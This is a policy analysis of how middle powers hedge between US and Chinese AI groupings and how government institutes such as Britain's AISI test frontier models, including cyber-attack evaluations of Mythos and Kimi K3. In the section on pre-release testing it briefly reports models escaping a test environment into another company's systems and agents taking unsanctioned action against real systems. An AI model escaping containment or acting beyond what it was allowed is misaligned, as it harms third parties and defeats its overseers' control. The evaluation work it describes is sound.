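The Netherlands and the United States are in a dispute over chipmaking machines, but they are allies, and the Dutch government shows no sign of turning to China instead. Some other governments keep that option open. Since the end of 2025, the United States and China have each set up an international grouping on AI, so small and middle powers have had to consider whether to join one, both or neither.

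### Alignment, hedging and what resembles them

A state that sides with one great power faces a central dilemma, which the political scientist Glenn Snyder described in a 1984 article on alliances. It fears that its partner will fail to support it (abandonment) or will drag it into a dispute where it has little at stake (entrapment). Guarding against one danger tends to increase the other. A state that commits itself firmly is less likely to lose support, but it has more trouble staying out of its partner's quarrels, and the partner can take it for granted.

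The fears of abandonment and entrapment both apply to AI. The United States briefly abandoned its allies in June 2026 when it cut foreigners off from Anthropic's strongest models. The Dutch government's 2019 decision to block a sale to China that it had already approved looks more like entrapment, unless ministers had come to share the American worry.

Hedging is a way to limit both dangers. According to Cheng-Chwee Kuik, a Malaysian scholar who has written much of the literature on it, a hedging state avoids committing fully to either power and takes measures towards them that offset each other, so that it has something to fall back on. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, similarly treats hedging as insurance against committing too early to one side.

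Neutrality, balancing and indecision can each look like hedging, but they lead to different conduct. A neutral state would stay out of both groupings and apply the same rules to American and Chinese suppliers. A balancing state treats one power as a threat and builds up strength or partners against it, for example by removing Chinese equipment from its networks and copying American export controls. An undecided state puts off signing anything and prepares no fallback. A hedging state takes steps toward both powers. For example, it might sign a supply-chain pact with Washington and also keep a Chinese open-weight model ready to run on government servers.

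One test of hedging is whether a state's tie to one power would reduce the damage if its tie to the other broke. A country that sells beef to China and relies on American AI models isn't hedging in AI, however balanced its trade looks, because the beef sales wouldn't help if it lost access to the models.

Like any insurance, a hedge has a price. It is worth having if

*q* × *S* > *c* + *r*

Here *q* is the yearly chance of losing the main supplier, *S* is the loss the fallback would prevent, *c* is the yearly cost of the fallback, and *r* is the expected cost of annoying the main supplier. Suppose a cut-off from American models would cost a country $2 billion, or $500 million if it had a Chinese model ready. *S* is then $1.5 billion, and at a 10% yearly chance of a cut-off, the fallback is worth $150 million a year. If its chips and staff cost $60 million a year, the country should buy it.

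Suppose Washington responds by threatening to delay the country's chip licences. If the delay would cost $200 million and there is a 60% chance of it, *r* is $120 million and the hedge costs $180 million in total, which is more than it is worth. But if the chance of a cut-off rises to 15%, the hedge is worth $225 million and the country should pay for it. A great power can therefore discourage hedging by punishing it or by becoming a more reliable supplier.

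### The American offer

The State Department launched Pax Silica on 12 December 2025 with a declaration signed by the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India had also signed by February 2026. The number of signatories reached 24 after the June summit and 25 by August, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026).

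The *Pax Silica Declaration* commits its signatories to very little. In the Lithuanian government's copy, they "encourage" partnerships on everything from minerals to frontier models and support cooperation on protecting sensitive technology. The declaration sets no targets and requires no reports or votes. In return, signatories promise to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the whole range of AI technology.

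That promise failed its first serious test when, exactly six months after the signing, Washington cut off Anthropic's foreign users, including those in the six other founding states. On 25 June, with the models still unavailable in Europe, the European Commission signed the declaration for the EU (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). According to Brookings, middle powers make such decisions because they have not built a comparable framework of their own, even though they distrust Washington more than they used to.

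At the June summit, 35 states including the United States also signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published. The signatories support "pro-innovation regulation", cross-border investment and wider access to computing power, and they plan to explore exporting AI technology together.

Pax Silica members may receive some money, but little of it is firm. In March, the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into the Pax Silica Fund. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this the government had committed or spent. The whole fund would pay for less than 1% of a one-gigawatt data centre. The department has separately offered up to $50 million for a system to verify sensitive cargo, starting in Panama.

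The ten states that had joined by February went a little further on 15 November by signing the San Francisco Declaration. It sets up five working groups, including one on technology security, and defines which technologies and infrastructure the signatories want to protect. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that it creates no treaty obligations or trade bans. China's Science and Technology Daily, in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), called the group an "exclusive small circle".

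Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, lists similar complaints from other critics that the initiative is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. He still considers it the best-placed grouping of its kind. A signature may also be weaker evidence of a state's choices than it seems. The World Bank finds that the signatories share strong defence, economic and trade ties with the United States, so many of them were already aligned with it when they signed.

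### The Chinese offer

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and a thirteen-point plan for AI governance in July 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The proposal did not win formal approval that year. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including ten from Africa and twelve from Asia, signed an agreement to establish the organisation (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026).

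The founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan, and DW also lists Brazil, Serbia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela. According to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), eight more countries signed at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By 10 November there were 38 founding members, but only China had approved the agreement at home, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

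On paper, this is a more serious body than Pax Silica. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation, headquartered in Shanghai, that is supposed to follow the UN Charter and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The ministry's account sets out aims rather than duties, so it is unclear what members would have to do beyond taking part.

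They can expect mainly training and technical help. EconoTimes reports that the organisation will focus on practical partnerships and on building capacity in poorer countries. President Xi Jinping also used the launch to promote China's open-weight models. The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* contrasts Pax Silica, which provides access to investment along with shared controls, with China's offer of models that anyone can download.

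Any country can download a Chinese model without joining an organisation in Shanghai, which weakens China's offer of membership. Membership would become more valuable if China limited who could have its best models, which The Next Web reports Beijing is considering. Members would then depend on a Chinese promise of access, much as American allies depend on one from Washington.

Neither grouping has done much about catastrophic risk, meaning harm on the scale of mass deaths or a permanent loss of human control. The Pax Silica Declaration comes closest by calling trustworthy AI systems "essential" to its signatories' security and prosperity, but its specific provisions concern supply chains, investment and protecting technology. The June statement leans towards lighter regulation, though it also supports "secure and trusted" AI, a phrase a signatory could cite to defend requiring safety tests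 before a model's release.

RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists promoting safe and ethical AI among the objectives of China's organisation. Tanner and colleagues report that an action plan China released at the same time includes "security governance" as one of its eight areas. But no public account of the organisation mentions tests that a model must pass or a duty to report dangerous incidents. China, the host, is the only founding member with frontier labs, so any strict rule on frontier models would apply almost entirely to it.

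### Can a state in the middle become a broker?

Tran's study makes the most developed case that states between the two powers can do more than protect themselves. It uses the term "technological swing states" for countries with real technical capacity and enough freedom to work with both sides. It argues that regulators rely on certificates, audits and documentation because developers cannot fully explain why a large model gives a particular answer, and companies and governments often keep the details secret. When rival powers cannot check each other's models directly, a third country with trusted institutions might do the checking, or at least write procedures that both can accept.

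Tran illustrates each of three strategies with one country. South Korea uses delay and hedging. More than half of its chip exports went to China in 2024, but it depends on the United States for defence and technology. Seoul won American exemptions for Samsung and SK Hynix factories in China, which gave the companies time to adjust investments worth billions of dollars.

Singapore practises selective alignment, working with different powers on different subjects. It has data centres run by American companies and many submarine cables. Industry groups have used its voluntary AI governance framework, first issued in 2019, as a template. Singapore can adjust its partnerships more easily than South Korea because rules and software are easier to change than factories.

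India practises what Tran calls normative intermediation, which means changing how other states define the problem. As chair of the G20 in 2023, it moved discussion towards development and inclusion. Tran argues that similar language appeared in later negotiations, and that powerful states had to adopt it to keep their legitimacy.

The study relies on process tracing and case histories, but includes little analysis of what would have happened otherwise. The United States had its own reason to keep the Korean factories running, since a sudden shutdown could have disrupted its companies' memory supply. Development is popular with most governments, so India may have asked for language that the G20 would have adopted anyway. Tran acknowledges that three cases are only a start and that the paper offers no fully specified causal theory. The paper also counts influence whether or not a state intended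 it, which is a looser standard than Dür's.

Later events weaken the Korean case. Washington withdrew the companies' open-ended exemptions in August 2025 and moved them to yearly approvals. Tran also counts South Korea's place in the top tier of the AI Diffusion Rule as protection, although the rule did not last.

The evidence concerns trade exemptions, voluntary frameworks and the wording of declarations, and none of it shows an American or Chinese lab changing how it tests or releases a frontier model. Rivals may plausibly need a trusted go-between, particularly to check compliance with a future agreement on dangerous training runs, but the three countries haven't yet acted as one.

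### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates is an example of a state that gained by giving up a hedge. Its main AI company, G42, is based in Abu Dhabi and chaired by the country's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed. For years G42 used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese technology firms while also buying American chips. This was a real hedge because Chinese suppliers could have replaced some of what American ones provided.

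The United States made it harder to hedge between Washington and Beijing. In 2023 it extended its chip licence requirements to the Gulf. That December, Peng Xiao, chief executive of the Emirati AI company G42, told the *Financial Times* that the company could not work with both sides and was phasing out Chinese hardware. The following month, the chairman of a congressional committee on China nevertheless asked the Commerce Department to consider export controls on G42 itself. The company's investment fund then sold its Chinese holdings, including a stake in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. As part of the deal, the two companies gave security assurances to the American and Emirati governments.

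The largest reward came a year later, when the two governments announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi during President Trump's visit in May 2025. Its planned capacity is five gigawatts. The first part, Stargate UAE, would provide one gigawatt, with 200 megawatts planned for 2026 (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*). The partners in Stargate UAE are G42 and five foreign companies, including OpenAI and Nvidia. The first 200 megawatts would be enough for one of today's frontier training clusters, and the full gigawatt for at least five.

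Licences arrived more slowly than the announcements. In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if it met security and reporting conditions. The Emirates signed the Pax Silica Declaration in January 2026. In February, G42 proposed a system for showing that it met the initiative's security demands, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). If other countries adopt G42's system, the Emirates will have made a modest contribution to security rules by influencing how buyers prove that chips stay where they should, although Washington will still decide what buyers have to prove.

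In November 2025, Saudi Arabia's state-backed company Humain received the same chip allowance as the Emirates. Saudi Arabia was still outside Pax Silica in January 2026 but already had a substantial AI deal with Washington, according to Gulf News' *Major move*. Countries therefore did not have to sign the Pax Silica declaration to get chips, and a bilateral deal with Washington mattered more.

That bargain may extend well beyond AI. In 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported that the United States had relaxed chip curbs for the Emirates after the Emirates supported it in the conflict with Iran. The Emirates has its own reasons to fear Iran, so this is not a clear case of entrapment. But if supporting a war improves a country's access to chips, a government has more to lose by staying out of the next one.

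The Emirates still hedges in its wider diplomacy, and in 2024 it joined BRICS, the group of large emerging economies that includes China and Russia. In advanced AI, however, it has largely aligned with the United States. It has given up much of its Chinese alternative and is building on American chips, so a new American restriction would hurt it more now than in 2022. In exchange, it has obtained computing power that few countries of its size could hope for. No published term of these deals gives it a say over how OpenAI tests the models that will run in Abu Dhabi.

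### Kazakhstan, Singapore, India and Malaysia

Kazakhstan has hedged most openly. It joined Pax Silica at the summit of 25 and 26 June 2026, and three weeks later its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the agreement for China's organisation in Shanghai. Joining both fits its wider foreign policy, since it borders Russia and China and has long tried to keep good relations with every major power. It could also benefit from both Pax Silica, which deals mainly with minerals and chip supply chains, and China's organisation, which mainly promises technical help.

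Singapore hedges between the United States and China in the technology it uses, though not in the agreements it signs. According to Ng (2025), in *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain*, it was one of the seven founders of Pax Silica, which its digital ministry described as a shared commitment to prosperity, technological progress and economic security. But some versions of its SEA-LION language models are built on Google's Gemma and others on Alibaba's Qwen. If either company stopped publishing its weights, Singapore's developers could continue with the other's.

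India was not among the first signatories of Pax Silica, but it signed on the last day of the AI summit it hosted in February 2026, sooner than Bhandari (2026) had expected in *India Signs the Pax Silica*. IANS's *US, India bet big on AI, reject fear politics* reports that India and the United States agreed a joint statement at the same time, which rejects the "paralysis of fear" about AI and promises to bring their regulatory systems closer together. Both India and the Trump administration had wanted growth-friendly rules for years, so the agreement shows that they shared preferences, but not that India changed American policy. India has moved towards Washington on AI without leaving BRICS.

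Malaysia has had little room to hedge between the United States and China. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that the country would run a national AI system on Huawei's chips, and her office withdrew the remarks the next day. In July 2025 the trade ministry began requiring permits to export American AI chips, in response to an American complaint about smuggling to China. American technology companies are building large data centres in Malaysia, and Chinese firms rent computing power there too. It looks as if companies do most of the hedging and the government adjusts whenever Washington objects.

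### Who has signed what

The table adds two earlier texts to the recent ones. The Bletchley Declaration came out of the first AI safety summit, in Britain in 2023, and both the United States and China signed it. In July 2025, BRICS leaders issued a statement that puts the United Nations at the centre of AI governance. A dash means no known signature.

| State | Bletchley Declaration (2023) | BRICS statement (2025) | Pax Silica Declaration | San Francisco Declaration (2026) | World AI Cooperation Organization |
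|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Yes | – | December 2025 | Yes | – |
| South Korea | Yes | – | December 2025 | Yes | – |
| Singapore | Yes | – | December 2025 | Yes | – |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | Yes | January 2026 | Yes | – |
| India | Yes | Yes | February 2026 | Yes | – |
| Netherlands | Yes | – | June 2026 | – | – |
| Kazakhstan | – | – | June 2026 | – | July 2026 |
| Indonesia | Yes | Yes | – | – | July 2026 |
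| Brazil | Yes | Yes | – | – | July 2026 |
| Vietnam | – | – | – | – | July 2026 |
| Malaysia | – | – | – | – | – |
| Canada | Yes | – | – | – | – |

Kazakhstan is the only state here that has joined both rival groupings. India and the Emirates have offset their commitments less strongly, by signing both the BRICS statement and Pax Silica. All three of Tran's swing states are now in the American grouping, and none is known to have signed the Chinese agreement. Judged by signatures alone, South Korea and Singapore would look as aligned as Japan.

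But signatures don't show the hedges that would matter most in a cut-off, such as Singapore's Qwen-based models and South Korea's factories in China. A lack of signatures is even less informative. Canada and Malaysia have joined neither grouping, but neither country is neutral or merely undecided. Canada's strategy is to build at home and work with allies, while Malaysia does business with both sides.

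The first column is also the only one with a text explicitly warning of catastrophic harm from frontier models. Nine of the twelve states signed that text in 2023. None of the nine has obtained a similar warning in the declarations Washington has since asked them to sign.

### How American conditions have narrowed the choice

In August 2026, Reuters obtained a draft letter from the State Department to the signatories of the June statement on AI opportunity. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the department wrote, according to The Jerusalem Post's version of the story. It described Pax Silica as a commitment that a country could not combine with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Kazakhstan was the only country Reuters knew of that had joined both the US and Chinese groupings. An American official said that partners "can't have it both ways",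 according to bne IntelliNews' *Washington may force Kazakhstan to choose between competing US, China AI alliances* (2026).

The draft had no date, and Reuters could not determine whether the department would send it. No country that had joined after February was among the signatories in San Francisco in November, so Kazakhstan's absence is not evidence of punishment. Even an unsent letter can discourage a government from signing a second agreement.

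Brookings notes that the State Department worded the condition broadly. Because the draft does not name China, Washington could apply the condition to a project among middle powers that has nothing to do with Beijing, perhaps even to a coalition like the one behind the Paris Call on AI safety. Brookings also lists other ways the United States could respond to an independent effort, such as conditions on chip licences, stricter terms in cloud contracts, tariffs on semiconductors and pressure through security relationships. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of Pax Silica, has called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive", according to the Asia Society (2026).

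The chip rule of November 2026 constrains countries more than any letter does. It limits computing for Chinese companies, so a host such as Malaysia or Singapore can no longer freely serve both sides from the same American chips. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. Four days later, the rule added it to the countries that need licences for advanced chips, alongside Brazil and Indonesia, which had joined China's organisation. Loyalty to Pax Silica evidently did not earn Singapore an exemption, which weakens the argument for giving up a hedge to please Washington.

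American policy has thus encouraged both siding with the United States and hedging. The draft letter made it riskier to annoy the United States, but the June cut-off made it more likely that a country would need a fallback. In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department adviser, expected growing calls for sovereignty to lead much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models, "at least on the margin". Governments can use those models without signing anything, so the letter's condition on membership would barely affect this kind of hedge, though a ban on Chinese models would affect it far more.

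### Influence or room for manoeuvre

Hedging might give a state some influence over the rules on AI risk. When two powers compete for partners, a state that could still side with either can ask for more than one whose loyalty is certain. A country that both sides trust might also host talks or inspections that neither would accept on the other's territory. In 2025, for example, Singapore brought together researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere to agree on priorities for AI safety research. This was a small version of the brokerage Tran describes, and a state closely aligned with either power would have found it harder to arrange.

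Small and middle powers have asked for chips, investment, training and exemptions from export controls, and have sometimes got them. So far, none is known to have made its membership in a great power's coalition conditional on safety tests or limits on dangerous models. The governments that joined Pax Silica in 2026 accepted a declaration that seven others had agreed in 2025. Its opening passages are the same in the December 2025 text, published as the Australian Department of Industry's *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), and in the later Lithuanian copy. China's partners had a year between proposal and signature to ask for changes, but outsiders can't tell whether they did without seeing the drafts.

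A would-be broker also has to remain acceptable to both sides, which discourages it from demanding anything that either would find burdensome. Research priorities are easy to agree on because they don't require anyone to delay a model. Rules that impose real burdens would be a much harder test of a broker's position. Austria's neutrality made Vienna a convenient home for the International Atomic Energy Agency, but the agency's inspection powers came from agreements that much stronger states supported.

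Siding with the United States hasn't produced a better result on catastrophic risk than hedging has. Britain, Japan and the Netherlands are among America's closest partners, and the declarations they have signed under Pax Silica contain no more on the subject than Kazakhstan's. Hedging does offer protection to a state that wants to regulate. If a lab or its government threatens to withdraw a model because a country insists on safety tests, the country can hold out longer if it has another model ready. But the most likely replacement is an open-weight model from China, and users can remove its safeguards. A government that relied on this fallback to enforce strict rules against an American lab would have to explain why, after the lab refused safety tests, it turned to a model it couldn't control.

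## Testing models as a source of influence

A government gains influence by sharing test results, whereas supplies such as chips and electricity give it leverage only if it is prepared to withhold them. A state has technical authority when others believe what it says about a model's abilities because it has tested the model. A lab has reasons to exaggerate what its model can do or to play down the dangers, so governments and customers may want a second opinion.

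### How an institute tests a model

An AI security institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Britain founded its AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023. Ten other countries have similar bodies, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

Testers need access to a model, and before its release only the developer can provide that access, for example through an account on the developer's servers. Ideally the developer also switches off the safeguards that make the public version refuse dangerous requests, since refusals would hide what the model can do.

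The testers then choose tasks and try to get the model's best performance on them, which specialists call elicitation. They adjust the prompts, provide software tools and give the model more time to work. If they do this badly, a dangerous model can look harmless. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the international network of institutes, recommends recording every adjustment and checking automatic grading against human judgment on a sample of answers.

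Finally, the institute reports its findings and decides how much to make public. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Canadian institute favours as much openness as possible but would withhold details of biological, chemical or hacking tests that could help an attacker.

Access to models before release usually depends on the developer's consent. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) notes that AISI has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others. No law obliges these developers to hand over a model. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee list the lack of a legal obligation among ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety. Computer Weekly recalls reports from 2024 that AISI could not get some of the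 models that developers had agreed to share.

### Eight countries compared

Most countries in the network spend far less on testing than Britain does. The amounts below are what governments announced, and they cover different periods.

| Country | Form of the institute | Announced funding |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Part of a ministry, with more than 100 technical staff | About £66 million a year |
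| Canada | Government institute that also funds outside research | C$50 million over five years |
| Australia | Part of the industry department, planned for early 2026 | About A$30 million |
| Singapore | Research centre at Nanyang Technological University | S$50 million for the whole centre |
| Japan | Office within a government IT agency | No separate figure |
| South Korea | Unit of a state research institute, with about 30 staff planned | No separate figure |
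| France | Partnership of existing public bodies, without its own legal status | No separate figure |
| Kenya | No comparable institute when it joined the network in 2024 | – |

The British institute's annual budget is more than ten times that of its Canadian counterpart. None of the institutes began with legal power to demand access to a model, so the larger practical difference between them is which ones the labs trust with early access. According to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), AISI, American agencies and more than 50 companies and other organisations had access to Anthropic's Mythos model by early June, and the European Union had been offered it. Chatham House describes the rest of the world as excluded, which would include most of the institutes in the table.

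### The Claude Mythos evaluation

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said the model could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Only selected organisations had access, so outsiders could not easily tell how much of this was marketing. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* explains that AISI could compare Mythos with older models because it had early access and had run the same kinds of test since 2023.

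AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In "capture-the-flag" challenges, a model has to break into a system and retrieve something hidden there. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model had completed before April 2025. The other test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company's network in 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

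Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The simulated network also had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but could not say whether it would get past good defences. This finding was narrower than Anthropic's claim. A month later, AISI tested a newer version, which finished The Last Ones six times in ten. It also finished a second simulation, which no model had solved before, three times in ten, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

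The evaluation raised Britain's standing. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told reporters in April that many countries wanted to learn from AISI. She also promised that guidance on testing would come out in July, and the network delivered it.

Decisions that the Mythos results changed are harder to find. Anthropic restricted the model before AISI published anything, and the EU got its offer of access through its own talks. AISI advised organisations to install security updates, control access and keep good logs. By October the British government had used frontier AI to find and fix more than 1,000 possible flaws in its own systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), but it might have done so without the evaluation.

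AISI's work on safeguards is better evidence of influence, because a frontier lab changed its product in response to a foreign government's testing. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, and that some had led to engineering fixes. OpenAI's own testers might have found some of the same flaws later, but probably not all of them before users did.

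### The Kimi K3 assessment

In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested a Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Moonshot had launched the model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The two institutes released their results on 23 July, so other governments had about four days to react before anyone could download a copy.

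CAISI (2026) gives the main results. ExploitBench tests how well a model can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The most serious outcome is "arbitrary code execution", which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

| Test | GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model | Kimi K3 | Best American closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
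| Arbitrary code execution | – | 0 of 41 tasks | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress in The Last Ones | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete runs of The Last Ones | – | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 |

Kimi K3 attempted the attacks despite its safeguards. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, so the table compares the most the models can do. The public versions of the American models would refuse more. Woodward and Rogoyski add that Kimi K3's overall hacking score is uncertain because it rests on a single benchmark.

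These results can support different policies. According to a post on Damus (2026), Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, cited them as proof that the United States was still ahead. But Kimi K3 got about as far through the simulated network as Claude Opus 4.6, which had been the second-best model in AISI's tests three months earlier. That lead is short for anyone worried about attackers with free access to a strong model.

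Moonshot still published the weights after the assessment, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. AISI had planned to test the model more fully once the weights were public. An institute can test public weights without anyone's permission, but by then it is too late to fix or recall the model. The results are still useful to a government that keeps such a model as a fallback, because they show how strong the model is and that it needs outside controls.

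### Seventeen days without new models

Britain's early access to American models proved fragile in September 2026. After Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the institute until American agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials wanted to secure American systems first, with one giving the reason as "because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request came as the two firms launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

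Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported on 12 October that Washington had dropped the request. The same day, the British government said AISI was testing the latest models after "work with leading AI developers and the US Government". British diplomacy and AISI's usefulness to the labs may have helped, or American agencies may simply have finished their own reviews. Whatever the reason, AISI now needs consent from both the developer and the developer's home government.

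In October the British government proposed a clause that would give it the legal power to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). But in December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory independent testing of frontier models. He feared that Britain could lose access to foreign technology if it passed such a law, according to *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (Business Quarter, 2026).

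### From safety to measurement

Governments agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to link their institutes, and the network began work that November. Its members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China is not a member.

Members of the network have learned more from its joint tests about testing than about particular models. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same Meta model and found that small differences in method changed the scores. In a later exercise led by Singapore, members put more than 6,000 translated prompts to two open-weight models in ten languages, including Malay and Kiswahili. The strength of the safeguards varied between languages, and automatic graders did not always agree with human ones. A third exercise tested AI agents on tasks involving data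 leaks, fraud and hacking, and again concentrated on method. The language tests show what smaller members can add, because an American lab may have few people who can judge an answer in Kiswahili.

In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network's stated purpose is now to improve the science of testing, partly so that people trust AI enough to use it. The American and British institutes had already removed "safety" from their own names, Britain's in February 2025, so Washington was not solely responsible for the move away from the word.

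American influence is easier to see in the network's first guide. Britain promised the guide and coordinated the work, but the text builds on a draft from the American standards agency NIST. In February, CAISI (2026) wrote that the members' preliminary consensus reflected many of its own efforts, and that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. The guide mentions free testing software from Britain and Singapore only as examples of tools that come with public tests.

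The guide is also limited to ready-made tests that a computer can grade. It leaves out attempts to break safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person do harm, and the interpretation of results. It refers readers elsewhere for the special problems of testing agents, so another institute could not use it alone to repeat AISI's work on Mythos. Members intend to cover agents next.

### Shared evidence

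Britain and Singapore have each sponsored a document meant to give governments a common starting point. Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report after the 2023 Bletchley summit. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and about 100 experts contributed. An interim version appeared in May 2024. The technology secretary sent the first full edition to Parliament in January 2025 (Kyle, 2025), and a second followed in February 2026.

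The International AI Safety Report summarises research on what AI can do, what could go wrong and how well safeguards work. It does not recommend policies, which makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to accept the same account of the risks. But it relies mostly on published evidence and becomes outdated quickly. The 2026 edition, for example, came out two months before Anthropic announced Mythos.

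Singapore's 2025 meeting of researchers from rival countries produced the Singapore Consensus, which sets out research priorities. More than 100 participants, including some from American labs and Chinese universities, sorted the priorities into three groups: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. They argued that competitors can gain by sharing some of this work, because an accident at one lab could harm all of them. RSIS's *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025) counts the consensus among the ways Singapore acts as a convenor.

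The Consensus does not commit anyone to fund the research. Neither document is known to have changed how a lab tests or releases its models, though both may have affected how officials think about the risks.

### Advice without a veto

The British MPs' report points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the government's assessment differs from the company's. AISI can warn that a model is dangerous but cannot stop its release.

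Testing just before release can also come too late. In July 2026 OpenAI was evaluating several models with reduced safeguards when they escaped the test environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A British test shortly before launch would not have prevented this. Woodward and Rogoyski blame poor containment and argue that regulators pay too much attention to the terms of public release.

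An institute may also trade independence for access. A lab that it criticises harshly may withhold its next model, and the institute's own government may be seeking investment from the same lab. There is no public evidence that AISI has softened a finding, but this would be hard to detect. AISI has published results that embarrassed developers, including cases in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems during its tests.

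There is a case for keeping testers separate from regulators. A lab's engineers may be franker with an institute that cannot fine them, and the MPs themselves want ministers who answer to Parliament to decide which risks are acceptable. These are good reasons not to give AISI a veto, but they don't count against giving the government one. Without one, Britain may learn about a danger early and still have to rely on the lab to act.

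Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to depend less on early access. They suggest that it help private testing firms grow, study ways to verify claims about AI systems, and develop Inspect, its free testing software, into an industry standard. This kind of influence would be more durable, because Washington can ask a lab to withhold a model from Britain but can't easily stop testers around the world from using software they already have.

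### What states without an institute can use

A small state can start with Inspect or with Project Moonshot, a Singaporean tool unrelated to the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Both include many public tests. The French institute advises evaluators with few resources to identify the decision a test should inform, then run quick tests to see whether a larger one is worthwhile.

A health ministry that wants to know whether a model answers patients' questions accurately in the national language could write 400 questions and have nurses check a sample of the automatic grades. With 400 questions, the margin of error from sampling is about five percentage points, small enough to reject a poor model. A few staff could do this in several weeks, and a foreign institute is unlikely to do it for the ministry.

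For hacking or biological risks, the ministry would do better to use results from larger institutes. This works best for open-weight models, because the ministry can run the same version that others tested on its own servers, while a company can change a hosted model at any time. Singapore and Rwanda have launched an AI Playbook for Small States, which collects national strategies from members of the Forum of Small States.

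A country that relies on another government's test results is relying on a source with its own interests, as Lutnick's use of the Kimi K3 findings showed. ExploitBench is public, so a sceptical government with enough computing power and a few security specialists could rerun that part of the assessment.

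## Technical standards and domestic law

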